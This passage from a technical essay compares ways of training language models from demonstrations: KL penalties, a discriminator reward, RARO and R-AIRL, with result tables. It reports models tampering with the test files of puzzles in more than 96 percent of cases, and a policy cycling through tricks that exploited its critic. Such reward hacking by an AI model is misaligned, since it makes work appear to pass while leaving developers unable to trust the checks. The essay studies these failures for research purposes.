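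### Why the KL penalty did so little

A KL penalty is the obvious cheaper way to keep a policy near its demonstrations. Damani and colleagues ran SFT followed by RLVR on the stories and the puzzles with the penalty's weight, $\beta$, set to 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The strongest penalty kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones, but not as close as VARL did, and it limited the improvement in quality. On the puzzles, every setting ended with more than 96 percent tampering. (VARL's own story runs used 0.001.)

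They attribute this to the penalty working token by token, while qualities such as honesty or tone belong to whole outputs. A tampered file can reuse most of the wording of an honest one. That is part of the explanation, but the token terms add up to a divergence between whole outputs, so tampering still adds to the penalty. The bigger problem may be that the penalty is too small. Suppose the starting model tampers in only 1 percent of its attempts. A policy that always tampers, in the same ways, has a divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6, from the starting model. At the strongest setting, the resulting penalty is 0.046. If honest attempts pass 20 percent of the time, tampering raises the average reward by 0.8.

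The penalty would have to be about 17 times stronger to cancel that gain, and a penalty that strong would also make it harder for the policy to learn to solve the puzzles. The experiment didn't test one, so it shows only that ordinary settings don't protect human habits against a large reward. The discriminator is better suited to protecting those habits because its reward falls specifically for features that separate the policy from the demonstrations, which leaves the policy free to change in other ways.

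### Learning without a verifier

In Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment, the discriminator learned manner from the examples but not competence, so the verifier was still needed. The model trained only on the discriminator's reward made human-looking edits but didn't fix more bugs. Other methods have had more success at learning competence from examples.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduced RARO, in which one language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy answers questions. The critic receives an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy gets 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. Both get a partial reward for a tie. Without the tie option, the critic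 would have to guess between two equally good answers, and the policy's reward would be noise.

The table compares RARO with other ways of training Qwen2.5 models. Countdown here is the plain number puzzle, with no test file to change. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown demonstrations and judged the models' poems against experts' poems.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model (%) | DeepMath, 7B model (%) | Poems preferred to the expert's, 7B model (%) |
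|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| RLVR | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO beat SFT on all three tasks and came close to RLVR on Countdown, where checking an answer takes only simple arithmetic. It fell further behind RLVR on DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems that are often as hard to check as to solve. This suggests that the critic works partly by checking whether answers are correct. When Cai and colleagues removed the critic's reasoning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's DeepMath accuracy dropped from 41.3 to 35.9 percent, almost the same as SFT's 35.7. Damani and colleagues' discriminator outputs a probability without reasoning first, which may be why it didn't improve correctness.

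On Countdown, where a verifier does exist, RARO needed more training steps than RLVR to reach similar accuracy. Without a store of past answers for the critic to train on, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks that exploited the critic. Even with the store, rewards swung up and down during training on poetry.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic to score the reasoning itself. Their method, R-AIRL, can score every token, one token in every 15, or only the last token. The table shows its best version in each case. The last column shows results for models rewarded for reaching the known answer, as in RLVR.

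| Model and benchmark | SFT (%) | R-AIRL (%) | Reward for the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, school mathematics | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B, school mathematics | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 48.1 | 50.6 | 53.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, medical questions | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |

R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine combinations that Fanconi and colleagues tested, and both losses were with the Llama model. This comparison uses the best of three versions of R-AIRL, which somewhat favors it. With Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, the version that scores every token reached only 38.4 percent, far below SFT. Training with a reward for correct answers beat R-AIRL in all nine combinations.

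The learned reward has other uses, though. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and picked the one with the highest reward, which improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The reward can also help locate a mistake, which a pass/fail result can't do. When they planted single errors in correct solutions to school mathematics problems, the sharpest drop in reward fell within seven tokens of the error in up to 86 percent of cases.

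The method is only loosely verifier-free. Its critic learns from good and bad examples of reasoning, and the policy's reasoning counts as good if it ends in the same answer as the expert's. On benchmarks with one right answer, this is almost the same check RLVR uses. The developer can do without a separate answer key only because the demonstrations contain the answers.

### The norm or the signature of its author?

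A discriminator is trained to tell whether a human wrote something. A developer who uses it as a reward hopes that the features that best identify human work also make it good. This held for small edits but not for story length.

R-AIRL provides the clearest test. Fanconi and colleagues first counted all expert reasoning as good and all the policy's reasoning as bad, so the critic only had to recognize the source. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting reward solved 31 percent of school mathematics problems. When they also counted the policy's reasoning as good if its answer agreed with the expert's, the model solved 56 percent, and the correlation between the reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. They then added expert solutions with deliberate errors to the bad examples, so the expert's style was no longer a reliable sign of good reasoning. The reward's correlation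 with correctness rose to 0.54, while its correlation with formatting fell to 0.11, from 0.28 in the first version.

Those corrections worked because Fanconi and colleagues could tell right answers from wrong ones. Making similar corrections for a norm such as restraint would require people to label which human repairs follow it. VARL's verifier helps by removing outputs that fail, but among passing repairs the discriminator still learns only which ones look human. If contestants used short variable names and left out comments, the policy would get more reward for doing the same, even if a reviewer would prefer clear names.

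Damani and colleagues don't report a test that separates the two. One such test would give the discriminator a one-line fix by a model and a needless rewrite by a person, with the usual signs of authorship removed or swapped. A discriminator that had learned the norm would score the fix higher. Even then, the result wouldn't show whether the contestants cared about reviewers or wanted to type less. Any reward inferred from behavior has this ambiguity.

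The feature map lets a developer rule out some false signs of quality. For example, deleting comments from both sets of programs would stop the discriminator from using them, but it would also stop the policy from learning when people write comments. Ho and Ermon introduced the discriminator partly so that researchers wouldn't have to choose features, and using a feature map means making some of those choices again. If the map keeps only the number of changed lines, the policy can match people perfectly on that number without learning how they name variables or which parts of the program they leave alone.

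With current models, choosing features often means writing a prompt, such as the five headings for stories. That is easier than programming each feature, but it resembles writing a rubric. A rubric also specifies which answers are better, while a feature map only specifies what to compare, and the preference comes from the demonstrations. Cai and colleagues found it hard to extract a compact, stable set of criteria from their critic, which could give high scores to very different answers at different points in training. A reviewer who objects to an explicit penalty on edit size can read it and propose another, but a developer has to infer from examples what a discriminator rewards.
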